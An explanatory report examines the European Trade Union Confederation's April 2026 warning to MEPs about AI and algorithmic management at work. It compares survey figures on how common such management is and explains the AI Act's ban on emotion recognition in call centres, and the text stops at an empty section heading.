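# The European Trade Union Confederation's warning to the European Parliament that workplace AI is "out of control"

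## What did ETUC tell the European Parliament in April 2026?

On 15 April 2026, Giulio Romani, a confederal secretary of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the umbrella body of Europe's trade unions, told a meeting at the European Parliament in Brussels that artificial intelligence was already harming people at work and that the European Union needed binding law to deal with it. Much of his speech concerned the software that companies use to assign tasks, set the pace of work, monitor how fast people go and score the result. ETUC issued a press release the same day, and its Estonian member confederation, EAKL, reposted the full text as *Artificial Intelligence already out of control in workplaces, MEPs warned* (2026). MEPs are members of the European Parliament. The headline is much stronger than anything ETUC quoted Romani as saying.

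### ETUC, Romani and the meeting

ETUC was founded in 1973. It says its members are 94 union organisations in 42 countries and ten European federations, and that it represents 45 million people. The EU has 27 member states, so some of those people work in countries where an EU law would not apply.

The EU recognises ETUC as the only representative union organisation at European level that covers all sectors, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. That makes ETUC, unlike an ordinary lobby group, one of the "social partners", the trade unions and employers' organisations that the European Commission must consult before it proposes employment law. BusinessEurope, which also sent a speaker to the meeting, is a social partner on the employers' side.

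Romani began as a union representative at the bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena, in Verona, in 1996, according to ETUC's biography, *Giulio Romani* (2023). He went on to lead the banking federation of CISL, an Italian union confederation, and joined CISL's national leadership in 2018. ETUC's congress in Berlin elected him in May 2023. When he spoke in Brussels, ETUC was already campaigning for a law on AI at work. Earlier in 2026 it had made almost the same demands in a statement that industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, published on its website.

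ETUC gave its warning at an interparliamentary committee meeting, to which the Parliament's Committee on Employment and Social Affairs (EMPL) invited members of national parliaments. The draft agenda, the European Parliament's *Human Work in the Digital Age* (2026), set aside a little over three hours for two sessions. Marinos Moushouttas, the labour minister of Cyprus, and Manuela Geleng, a director at the Commission, gave opening remarks.

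The morning's first session dealt with algorithmic management and with platform work, which people get through an app, such as food delivery. EMPL's background note for the meeting, also titled *Human Work in the Digital Age* (2026), described algorithmic management as the partial or full automation of managerial functions. These include assigning tasks, monitoring workers and evaluating them. The software that does this need not contain any AI. A simple program that counts how many parcels each person scans in an hour and flags the slowest is algorithmic management, so evidence about algorithmic management is not necessarily evidence about AI, or vice versa.

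Romani spoke in the later session, on digitalisation and psychosocial risks. EMPL's note defines psychosocial risks as aspects of how an employer designs and manages work that could cause physical or psychological harm. Its examples include high work intensity, harassment, unsocial hours, job insecurity and lack of autonomy. Burnout and depression are harms that may result from these risks, rather than psychosocial risks themselves.

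William Cockburn, head of the EU's agency for safety and health at work (EU-OSHA), gave the keynote in that session. Romani was on the panel with Estelle Ceulemans, a Belgian MEP; Marko Pavić and Adam Gomoła, from the Croatian and Polish parliaments; and Isaline Ossieur of BusinessEurope.

The agenda had speeches and discussion but no vote. The meeting was meant to feed into EMPL's own work on automation and psychosocial risks, as the committee's chair, Li Andersson, explained in the European Parliament's *Invitation to the Interparliamentary Committee Meeting (ICM)* (2026). The same day, EMPL debated a draft report by Ceulemans, who wanted a European directive on psychosocial risks. Committee members received the draft fairly well, as Agence Europe reported in *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), so Romani was addressing people who already leaned towards part of his case.

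### What Romani claimed

ETUC's account of the speech begins by paraphrasing Romani as saying that the risks of AI are no longer emerging but already widespread, and that they are contributing to Europe's "escalating stress epidemic". The words "stress epidemic" link to an earlier ETUC release, *Workplace stress epidemic killing 10,000 people a year*, which attributes 6,190 deaths a year from coronary heart disease and 4,843 from suicide after work-related depression to psychosocial risks at work across the EU and the UK. These figures cover psychosocial risks of every kind, including long hours, insecure jobs and bullying, so they don't measure how much AI contributes.

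Romani then gave the examples of call-centre workers, whose tone of voice AI now monitors, and warehouse workers, who run risks as they struggle to keep up with automated productivity targets. "Algorithmic systems determine work ..." said Romani, who described the result as "increased stress, fatigue, and even higher injury rates".

In that last remark, Romani is claiming that the software raises the number of injuries, not just that warehouses using it have many. ETUC gave no figure, company or study in the release for either example. This is normal for a press release and doesn't count against the claims, but the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

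Romani then turned from harm to law. "The current EU framework remains insufficient," he said. "Guidance alone is not enough." He complained that psychosocial risks are still too often treated as "an individual issue rather than a ...". For example, if a packer burns out trying to meet a target, an employer who pays for counselling instead of lowering the target is treating a problem with the work as the packer's own.

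In the remark about guidance, Romani was also rejecting the mildest option in a current dispute. The Commission has been consulting the social partners on options that range from guidance to legislation, as the Parliament's research service explains in *Psychosocial risks at work* (EPRS, 2026).

He said digital technologies "offer opportunities, such as increased flexibility and improved productivity", and that with the right rules and governance digitalisation "can improve working conditions". Without them, he warned, it could deepen inequalities and undermine well-being, but he did not ask for the software to be kept out of workplaces.

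### Romani's words and ETUC's

The story's two most prominent phrases, "out of control" and "Orwellian", do not appear in the words that ETUC attributed to Romani. "Out of control" appears only in the release's headline. "Orwellian" is in the opening sentence, where ETUC wrote that bosses are already abusing AI "to carry out Orwellian surveillance of workers". That sentence ends with "MEPs were told today" and names no speaker. The version on EAKL's site puts Romani's own remarks in quotation marks, with the longer statement also in italics.

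The Cypriot news outlet Politis did not preserve this distinction. Its article, *AI ‘Already Out of Control’ in Workplaces, ETUC Warns MEPs*, put the "Orwellian" sentence in quotation marks and followed it with "Romani said, according to an ETUC press release", though ETUC had not presented the sentence as a quotation from Romani. The article also had Romani saying that AI at work had "already reached crisis point", which summarises the headline fairly but the quoted speech poorly.

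The call-centre example is also a paraphrase, though this is less obvious. Romani may well have described it in detail, but ETUC did not quote him on voices or call centres. In his quoted line about injuries, he refers to "algorithmic systems", a wider class than the "Artificial Intelligence" in the headline.

The Parliament's agenda gave an address for watching the meeting live, but searches turn up no recording or transcript that would settle what else he said. The best check on ETUC's version is the summary of the speeches in the Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van drie interparlementaire bijeenkomsten over AI (AI-Days)* (2026), by a Dutch parliamentary delegation that took part in the meeting and has no stake in ETUC's version.

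In the Dutch summary, Romani argued that digitalisation makes psychosocial risks structural and systemic. He said it blurs the line between work and private life, lengthens working hours and adds to stress, while algorithmic management extends control and monitoring. The delegation thought he put most weight on a lack of transparency, with workers often not knowing the basis for decisions about their tasks, pay or schedules. He called the EU's current framework insufficient and asked for binding rules, with rights to information and consultation and limits on data processing.

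The Dutch summary does not use the phrases "out of control" or "Orwellian", or mention call centres, warehouses or injuries. These omissions may not mean much, since the delegation gave Romani only one paragraph and summaries often drop vivid examples. The two accounts agree on the core of the speech, which is that software adds to stress and surveillance and that EU law does not do enough about it. They differ in emphasis, since opaque decisions are the main theme of the Dutch summary but appear in ETUC's release only among its demands for a new law.

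A third account, *AI at work* (2026), comes from CEC European Managers, a federation of managers' organisations. It says ETUC asked for protection against algorithmic management and for safeguards that extend beyond platform work to the rest of the labour market. It does not mention the alarming phrases either.

Some other speakers that morning shared Romani's concerns. According to the Staten-Generaal, Cockburn drew a clear link between digital technology and higher work intensity, less autonomy and poorer communication, though he also saw uses for sensors and wearable devices in preventing accidents. Ceulemans thought that current health and safety law falls short on psychosocial risks, especially where digital monitoring and AI are involved. Andersson warned of surveillance and of work becoming dehumanised, but she considered the EU's existing laws a solid foundation rather than "insufficient".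 Ossieur, speaking for the employers, doubted that more rules would help.

The ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, gave the keynote of the earlier session and was more guarded than Romani. It wrote afterwards, in *Social dialogue critical to ensure positive outcomes of AI in the workplace*, that the effects of AI in the workplace "can be both positive or negative" and depend on factors including the system's purpose and design. This is close to Romani's own remarks about opportunities and rules, but hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology is already out of control.

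### What ETUC asked for, and who could grant it

ETUC wanted a binding law on psychosocial risks as part of the Quality Jobs Act, a package of employment legislation that the Commission planned to propose in late 2026. It also wanted what it called "an AI at work act", for which it made five demands, including a right for workers to overturn automated decisions. Its April wording does not make clear whether the AI at work act would be separate or part of the package, though its earlier statement had asked for legislation on AI at work inside the Quality Jobs Act. Of these two proposals, only the law on psychosocial risks appears in Romani's quoted words.

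The Parliament could grant neither request. With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, can then amend the proposal and pass or reject it. Before that stage, the Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose a law and recommend what it should contain, through a legislative own-initiative resolution under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission may refuse. It has three months to tell the Parliament what it will do or why it refuses, as ITPro noted in *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems at work*.

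Politis was also wrong to report that committee members were now expected to write ETUC's measures into the Quality Jobs Act, because MEPs had no text of the act before them. The MEPs Romani addressed could press the Commission, and they did. The Parliament had already asked for a law on algorithmic management in December 2025, and in October 2026 it asked for one on psychosocial risks, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks* (2026). At the end of November, the Commission had still not adopted its proposal, according to *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026).

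### What "out of control" could mean

ETUC did not explain what "out of control" meant in its headline. The phrase could mean at least three things: that the use of AI to manage workers is widespread, that it is harmful, or that no effective rules govern it. In writing about AI safety, the phrase often describes a system that acts against the wishes of the people who run it. ETUC cannot have meant this, because its next sentence describes bosses abusing AI to watch their workers, and a boss who does that has, if anything, too much control over the system.

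Romani's claim that the risks are "already widespread" fits the reading that "out of control" is about spread. Surveys can test the claim if they separate AI from algorithmic management in general and someone specifies what share of workers would count as widespread. Neither ETUC nor Romani gave a figure.

His remarks on stress, fatigue and injury concern harm, which is separate from how widely the software is used. Scheduling software could run in every supermarket in a country without hurting anyone, and a punishing target could injure workers even if only a handful of warehouses imposed it. Showing harm requires comparing workers managed by such software with similar workers who are not, rather than counting the firms that have bought it.

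The absence of effective rules is probably the reading closest to what Romani said, since most of his quoted statement is about law. That reading covers two different complaints, and the word "insufficient" fits both. The EU may have no rule against a practice and need a new law, or it may have a rule that employers ignore and nobody enforces, in which case a new law could also be ignored and unenforced.

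ETUC's older documents also point towards this reading. In March 2025 its executive committee adopted a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025), which holds that AI is "neither good or bad for workers" and that its effect depends on how it is used and "by whom it is being controlled". If the headline reflects the same view, "out of control" means that workers, unions and the law have lost control over employers.

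## How does software manage workers, and how many does it manage?

Most of what Romani described begins with an ordinary record of who did what and when. Such a record can lead to a decision about a worker. In a hypothetical example, a claims handler at an insurance company opens a claim on her screen, checks it, works out what the company owes and closes it.

### From a record to a decision

The program she works in logs when she opens and closes each claim. The company would want those times even if it had no interest in her speed, because they stop two people from working on the same claim and let customers check its progress. An employer can therefore have the data to monitor workers without buying a monitoring product. EPRS noted in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) that even digital tools not designed for management may function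 as management in practice.

Before a log can be used to judge a worker, somebody has to decide what to count, such as claims closed per hour, and that choice can matter more than anything that happens later. Suppose the handler closes 30 claims in an eight-hour day but spends two of those hours on the phone with a widow who can't find her husband's policy. She closes five claims an hour while at her screen, but averages 3.75 over the whole day. If the program does not log phone calls, her manager sees the lower figure.

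The program then compares this number with the company's target of five claims an hour. The company wants to know about anyone below 80% of that target. The handler is at 75%, so the program flags her.

The flag may have no effect on her, or it may lower the score that decides her bonus. The program could also send her different claims, give her worse shifts or draft a warning for her manager to sign. Employers increasingly use algorithms for all of these purposes, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. Some of the consequences also change the data the program collects next. If it sends her only simple claims, her rate will go up, while the colleague who gets the difficult ones will look slow.

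Software can monitor workers without managing them. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, therefore reserves "algorithmic management" for software that controls, coordinates or manages work "beyond mere monitoring". It divides algorithmic management into direction, such as allocating working time or deciding which task comes next, and evaluation, in which software assesses performance and rewards or penalises it. By this definition, an office that logged every claim but never acted on the log would have monitoring but no algorithmic management.

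The same tool often both guides workers and monitors them. According to a joint report by the Commission and the ILO, route-planning software in French logistics gives drivers real-time traffic and delivery information, and it can also lead to "extensive monitoring and surveillance of drivers". Desmarais quoted the report in the Euronews article *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*.

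### Fixed rules and machine learning

None of this needs AI. "Flag anyone below 80% of five claims an hour" is a fixed rule that a manager chose and could post for staff to read. Alessio Bertolini of the Oxford Internet Institute told Desmarais that algorithmic management has existed in some form since the 1990s.

With machine learning, the company instead gives a program the records of many thousands of past claims, and the program uses them to estimate how long each type usually takes. It might predict four minutes for a cracked windscreen and 50 for a house fire. A handler who closes 20 windscreen claims and seven fire claims in eight hours has reached only 68% of the flat target of 40 claims. But the predicted times for those 27 claims add up to 430 minutes, or 90% of the 480 she worked, so the program does not flag her.

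The model can be fairer than the rule, but it can also be harsher in a way that is hard to spot. If the handlers whose records it was trained on were skipping lunch, its predictions will reflect the skipped lunches, and a handler who takes her break will look slow. Nobody chose that standard, so nobody in the office may be able to explain it to her. With the rule, a manager who thinks a target of five is too high can change it to four.

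The difference between a rule and a model matters in law because some management tools fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI. It also matters for survey statistics, since scores from a rule and a model look the same on the handler's screen and she could not tell a pollster which she had.

### Where a person can step in

People can intervene at every stage. They choose what to log, what to count and where to set the target, and they can investigate a flag before acting on it or hear a complaint afterwards. According to EPRS, most tools now in use assist human managers and leave the decision to them.

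Employers give the same impression. In October 2026 the Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick EU opinion poll, of small and mid-sized companies. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 90% of the companies said people take the decisions, and that only 2% of decisions were fully automated.

The poll results depend heavily on what the companies counted as a decision. The claims program assigns claims many times a day without a supervisor approving each one. If each assignment counts, the office automates nearly all its decisions. The companies may have been thinking of larger decisions, such as whom to hire or dismiss.

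Even when a person approves the result, the approval can become a formality. Say the supervisor in the claims office receives 60 flags on a Friday afternoon and has an hour to review them, or one minute each. She sees the handler's 3.75 but not the phone call with the widow. She can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to write down a reason and answer for it if the handler turns out to be slow after all. The easiest course is to approve all 60, and the company can then truthfully report that a person made all 60 decisions.

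An outsider could not detect this from how often supervisors overrule the software. A rate of zero would fit this office, but also one where supervisors checked every case carefully and the software was always right. An outsider would learn more from knowing whether the supervisor has time to look, can see the underlying records and has the authority to change the outcome. The Flash Eurobarometer results do not cover these points.

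According to the European Parliament's background note for the April meeting, just over half of the workers under algorithmic management said there was a clear procedure for disputing an automated decision. The rest either had no clear procedure or did not know of one.

### Why the percentages disagree

Estimates of how common management by software is range from 2% to about 80%, mostly because pollsters counted different things. Suppose ten firms have 100 staff each, and four of them each use management software on 30 people. A survey of employers will find that 40% of firms use it, while a survey of all the staff will find that it manages 12% of workers (120 out of 1,000). Both figures are correct. But if 40 of those 120 workers don't know the software exists, only 80 will say yes, and the staff survey will report 8%, which is too low.

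The share of workers managed by software can also be higher than the share of firms using it. If one firm has 1,000 staff, nine have ten each, and only the large firm uses the software, on all its staff, then 10% of firms use it but it manages 92% of workers.

The choice of base can also mislead. Suppose two of the four firms in the first example use their software to monitor performance. They are half of the firms that have the software but only a fifth of all firms. A journalist who reports "half" and leaves out "of the firms that have it" makes monitoring seem more than twice as common as it is.

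### What workers report

The best-known figure comes from Eurofound's 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, in which about 26% of EU workers reported some form of algorithmic management, according to the European Parliament's note. Interviewers spoke face to face with more than 36,600 people in 35 countries, including all 27 EU members, and asked whether a computer program did certain management tasks. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts everyone who answered "to a large extent" or "to some extent".

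Among the employees surveyed for Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), not counting the self-employed, 19% said a program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks and 10% said one determined their working hours. These figures add up to 47%, far more than the 26% managed in at least one of these ways, so many of those workers must have software doing two or three of these things.

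Algorithmic management is most common in finance and real estate, in information and communications, and in transport and storage. It is least common in education, construction, and agriculture and mining. Clerical workers, technicians and machine operators report it most, while sales and service workers, managers and professionals report less of it. Eurofound adds that regulation may explain its use in financial services and transport, where some employers may be monitoring workers to comply with the law.

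The JRC ran a larger survey, AIM-WORK, in late 2024 and early 2025. Its interviewers phoned a random sample of mobile numbers in all 27 member states and reached 70,316 people. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report that digital systems monitored working hours for 37% of workers and recorded arrival and departure times for 36%. Algorithmic management was less common, though 24% of workers had their working time allocated automatically.

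That 24% is hard to reconcile with Eurofound's 10%, since the two surveys were only months apart and seem to measure nearly the same thing. The wording may explain part of the gap. If a manager fixes the number of hours in a contract and a program schedules them, the worker could reasonably say that software allocates her working time but does not determine her hours. Eurofound's figure also covers only employees. Still, the surveys are both large and careful, and their results differ by a factor of more than two, so there is little reason to be confident in either number on its own. EPRS also found that EU-wide surveys measure the adoption of algorithmic management inconsistently.

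The JRC team also grouped workers by the combination of digital monitoring and algorithmic management they face. About 2% are under "full platformisation", meaning they face every form the team identified. Another 7%, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, have their location monitored and their work directed by software. For 9%, many of them in finance and insurance, software monitors and evaluates their activity. A further 33% use digital tools but face neither monitoring nor algorithmic management, and 6% use no digital tools at all.

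Only a small minority of EU workers therefore have a machine tracking and scoring their every movement. But 2% of the EU's workforce is still several million people, and roughly three in five workers are subject to at least some digital monitoring or algorithmic management.

A third survey, Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024), is older and vaguer. The Verian Group interviewed 26,415 people across the EU for it in April and May 2024. Of those who had ever had a job, 24% said their workplace had used digital technologies to monitor workers' activities, 22% to allocate tasks, and 21% to assess performance, including for rewards or sanctions. These figures look close to Eurofound's, but that may be partly coincidence, because the respondents included retired people remembering their last job, and the questions covered what happened at the workplace, not necessarily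 to the respondent.

A survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority produced much more striking figures, but only for online platform workers. Three quarters of them said their time was constantly tracked, two thirds said their communications were monitored and half said their screens were under surveillance. These results cannot be applied to the call centres and warehouses Romani was talking about.

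### What employers report

The Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026 found that 42% of the EU's small and mid-sized companies already use AI, algorithmic management or automated systems, and another 21% plan to. The survey question grouped all three together, and the most common use was customer service, so a shop with a chatbot on its website could be among the 42% even if a manager writes every rota by hand. The summary line above Aloisi and De Stefano's article contrasts employers' distrust of AI for staffing decisions with the 42% who "already use it", as if they all used it for staffing.

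The same poll found that 36% use these systems to monitor performance and productivity, but news outlets disagreed about 36% of what. EUbusiness and Europe-Data.com's *Close to two thirds of European SMEs already use or plan to use AI* (2026) reported it as a share of all the companies surveyed, which EUbusiness called "the interviewed enterprises". The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported it as a share of only the companies that use AI or algorithmic management.

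The Brussels Times must be more accurate, because the figure for customer service was 47%, and only 42% of all companies use these systems at all. The 36% is therefore 36% of that 42%, or about 15% of the companies surveyed.

Most of the companies in the 15% called their use limited and experimental. The poll also left out the largest companies, which are probably the heaviest users, and a company counts the same whether it monitors one team or all its workers.

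According to Desmarais, a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that eight out of ten European companies use an automated tool to manage employees. ETUC's *Reply to the First Stage Consultation of Social Partners on the Quality Jobs Act* (2026) reports that the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 firms and found use widespread and growing, especially in the United States and parts of Europe. Managers also had worries about accountability, transparency and workers' well-being. The OECD figure is compatible with Eurofound's one in four, because a firm needs only one tool to count and that tool may affect only some of its staff.

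Visionary Analytics, a Lithuanian research agency working for the Commission, estimated a lower share, with a quarter of workplaces using algorithms or AI to automate decisions managers used to make. ETUC dates the estimate to 2023 and says the main uses were surveillance and evaluation and that use was projected to grow by 3% to 6% a year. Desmarais quotes the study's forecast that use will "grow rapidly in the next 10 years". If the annual growth compounds, the share of workplaces would rise from 25% to between 34% and 45% in ten years, a substantial but gradual increase.

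This quarter of workplaces and Eurofound's 26% of workers would confirm each other only if the workplaces with the software used it on nearly everyone or were much larger than the rest.

### How much of it is AI

None of these surveys measures the share of EU workers managed by AI specifically. Eurofound asked about "a computer program", the JRC asked about software in general, and the Flash Eurobarometer grouped AI with other technologies. The statistics that do isolate AI mostly cover uses other than managing workers.

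Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with ten or more employees whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and about 20% in 2025, according to ETUC, and the European Parliament's note gives a figure of 55% for large firms. The most common uses in 2025 were analysing written language (11.8% of firms) and creating images, video or audio (9.5%), according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. A firm that uses AI to summarise its contracts counts towards the 20%, whether or not it uses software to manage its staff.

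Estimates of AI use also vary greatly depending on the question asked. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that 70% of the euro-area firms it surveyed used AI but only 7% used it intensively, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* (2026).

Surveys of workers who use AI themselves are even further from Romani's subject, because a translator who asks a chatbot for a first draft is not being managed by it. In the JRC's survey, 30% of respondents had used an AI tool for work in the past year, mostly chatbots for writing and translation. By November 2026, the ECB was reporting that 44% of employed people in its euro-area survey used AI at least weekly, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

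Algorithmic management can be common in countries where few firms use AI. Romania and Poland had the lowest shares of firms using AI in Eurostat's 2025 figures, at 5.2% and 8.4%. Yet Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues list both among the four countries where algorithmic management is most common, along with Spain and Ireland. The comparison is rough because Eurostat counts firms while Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues count workers, but it suggests that AI is not the main technology managing workers.

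The main results sort as follows.

| Source | Result | AI or any software? | Does it show surveillance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, citing Eurofound's 2024 survey | 26% of workers | Any software | Partly; it mixes monitoring with tasks and hours |
| Eurofound | 19% of employees | Any software | Yes, of performance |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | 37% of workers | Any software | Yes, but only of working hours |
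| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | 24% of workers | Any software | No; it counts automatic allocation of working time |
| The Brussels Times, on the Flash Eurobarometer | 36% of users, so about 15% of small and mid-sized firms | Either | Yes, of performance |
| Desmarais, on the OECD survey | Eight in ten European firms | Any automated tool | Not by itself |
| ETUC, citing Eurostat | About 20% of firms with ten or more employees | AI | No |
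| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | 30% of workers | AI that workers use themselves | No |

Romani's "already widespread" is fair if it refers to software that manages people, since this software manages roughly a quarter of workers, who are no longer mainly couriers and drivers working through apps. The claim may also be true of AI in particular, the subject of ETUC's headline, but these figures can't establish that.

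Not every kind of monitoring in the table deserves ETUC's word "Orwellian". The JRC's 37% includes people whose employer records their hours electronically, as punch clocks did on paper cards. Eurofound's 19% are people who said a program monitors their performance. That is closer to what ETUC meant, but workers could answer yes whether the program totals their weekly sales or watches their face through a camera.

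### What employers tell their workers

ETUC argues that management by software is secretive as well as widespread, and cites the 2024 Eurobarometer as evidence of the secrecy. In that survey, 62% of people in work said they were aware of the use their employer makes of digital technologies to manage their activities or those of their co-workers. ETUC rephrases this as 62% being aware "that their employer makes use" of them, which makes it sound like a count of workplaces that have such software. It would be a poor count anyway, because Eurobarometer's broad definition of digital technologies included laptops, video calls and project-management tools.

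Fewer people, 49% of those in work, said their employer had informed them about it. That includes 16% who were told only that the technology was in use and 18% who received a detailed explanation of the benefits, the drawbacks and their rights. Employers and managers gave a slightly more favourable account, with 53% saying they had made sure their staff were informed and 22% saying they had explained in detail. Because the two groups' answers are close, workers' forgetfulness alone can't explain why so few reported a detailed explanation.

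According to ETUC, the same survey found that only 12% had been given access to their personal data and 6% to the results of the automated analysis. The claims handler would need those results, because unless she sees the 3.75, she has no reason to mention the phone call that explains it.

The 49% and the 18% are shares of everyone in work, including people whose employer may have had nothing to explain. Among workers managed by software, the share with a detailed explanation could well be higher than 18%. Eurobarometer found that people in logistics and in larger workplaces, where these technologies tend to be more common, were also the most likely to say their employer had informed them.

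Unions nonetheless say that a lack of information hinders them in practice. Tea Jarc, a confederal secretary of ETUC, told Desmarais that many workplaces introduce new ways of measuring performance without informing unions or workers. David Espinosa Gutiérrez of UNI Europa, the federation of service-sector unions, said in Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) that without information, unions have no real opportunity to negotiate.

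If Jarc is right, worker surveys miss some people who are managed by software, because workers can't report a system they have never heard of. Surveys may also wrongly include some workers, such as one who reads her shifts in an app and assumes the app set them when her manager did. Interviewing managers and staff at the same firms would show which error is more common.

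## May an employer use AI to judge a call-centre worker's tone of voice?

Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned employers from using AI to infer from a call-centre worker's voice that she is angry or bored and then penalising her for it. An employer may still use software to score what she says, and perhaps how loudly or quickly she says it. Romani's example of AI that monitors call-centre workers' tone of voice could therefore describe a legal or an illegal practice, depending on what the software does with the recording.

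### From a phone call to a score

Supervisors in call centres used to listen to a sample of each agent's calls, but software can go through all of them. It usually transcribes each call, then uses a list of keywords or a language model to check whether the agent did what the company wants, such as confirming the caller's identity, explaining the fees or apologising for a mistake.

Some products also analyse the sound itself. They measure features such as pitch, loudness, speed and the length of pauses, and feed them to a model trained on recordings that human listeners labelled as angry, calm or cheerful. The model might output an 80% probability that an agent was angry.

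Suppose a customer on a train asks an agent to speak up, and she replies, loudly and fast, "The refund will take five days." The transcript shows that she gave the right answer, but the voice model may label her as irritated.

The program combines these results into a score for the call. A manager can use the scores to decide who needs coaching, to set bonuses or to start disciplinary proceedings.

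Companies use "sentiment analysis" to mean the analysis of words or of voices, so the term alone does not show which one a worker faces. The trade publication CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* gives the example of a bank customer with a shaky voice whom the software flags as "frustrated". The flag may be based on negative language or on an emotion inferred from the voice.

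### What call centres are doing

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the UK, where the AI Act does not apply. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance were under constant voice recording, which "typically includes sentiment analysis". The figure does not show how many of those agents were subject to sentiment analysis, since a company can record calls without analysing them.

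Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. Managers and software suppliers typically assured workers that the software analysed only the technical content of a conversation, but many representatives worried that it might also be judging tone. Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation after the call centres introduced the software. Many representatives suggested that it could penalise certain accents or put neurodivergent staff at a disadvantage. The interviews don't establish whether the software judged tone, because the workers could not see the scoring criteria and many managers had only a limited understanding of the algorithms.

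According to the representatives, sentiment-related measures could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. For an agent with a monthly salary of £2,000 and a bonus of £300, that would be £120, or about 5% of her total pay.

The Guardian found that Co-op Legal Services, whose staff advise recently bereaved people on wills and probate, uses AI to score calls, as bdnews24.com reported in *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026). A system built on an OpenAI model assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers a pass or fail score. One worker told The Guardian that staff were being monitored on "absolutely every word that you say". The Co-op replied that the tool makes no decisions and helps clients receive "empathetic expert guidance". Software could look for empathy in an agent's words, such as an offer of condolences, or in her voice,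 but analysing her voice would be much harder to defend in the EU.

Few of these workers seem to know much about such systems. According to the Communication Workers Union's *T&FS*, 79.3% of the telecoms and finance members the union surveyed in 2024 were unaware of new technology at work and their ability to challenge it, and 95% had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked.

How managers use the scores seems to matter a good deal to workers. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Similarly, *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work* (2026), based on interviews with 34 call-centre workers, found that they tended to "see through" the technology and attribute their experiences to how their workplace and the wider economy were organised.

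### The Hungarian bank

The clearest documented case inside the EU, at Budapest Bank, predates the ban. The bank recorded all its customer-service calls and used software to analyse them automatically. Hungary's data protection authority discovered the practice during another investigation and opened a case in 2021, according to SCL's *Hungarian data protection authority issues EUR 650,000 fine* (2022).

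The software searched each call for keywords and assessed the speaker's emotional state. The bank used the results to monitor call quality and prevent complaints, but also to rate its staff's work and make them more efficient, according to *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* by the law firm CMS.

In February 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, or roughly €650,000, for breaking the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The fine is the largest of 75 in Hungary listed in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of such penalties. The authority also ordered the bank to stop the processing unless it could show a valid legal basis and a proper assessment of the risks. It told the bank to use only the employee data it needed and to inform those employees, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

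The authority wanted the bank to weigh employees' interests separately because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out. A good reason to analyse customers' emotions was not enough to justify analysing agents' emotions.

The case shows that at least one EU employer has used AI to analyse emotion in calls and used the results to rate its staff. A single case can't show how common the practice was in 2022 or in 2026. Some of the authority's objections concerned this bank's own failings, such as not informing people properly, so a better-prepared employer might have hoped for a different result before the AI Act, under which careful preparation is no longer enough.

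### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits anyone from selling, putting into service or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace" or education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban therefore applies to both the software's supplier and the employer, and it has no exception for workers who consent.

In February 2025 the European Commission explained its interpretation of the article in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. In an example that almost matches Romani's, a call centre breaks the law by using webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions, such as anger. The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, so an employer can't avoid the ban by having the software report an angry "attitude" instead of anger.

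The term "workplace" is also broad. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban covers virtual workplaces, job applicants and self-employed people, and applies from recruitment to dismissal. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch data protection authority also counts the home as a workplace when people work there, so an agent who takes calls at home has the same protection.

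Call centres can make little use of the exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The Commission says these don't cover analysing voices to spot staff who are close to burnout, or any general monitoring of stress. Medical use means treatment with certified medical devices or, for example, helping an employee with autism. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing fraud doesn't qualify. An employer could measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if that stress posed a specific danger, but could not then use the data to assess her performance.

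### What an employer may still do

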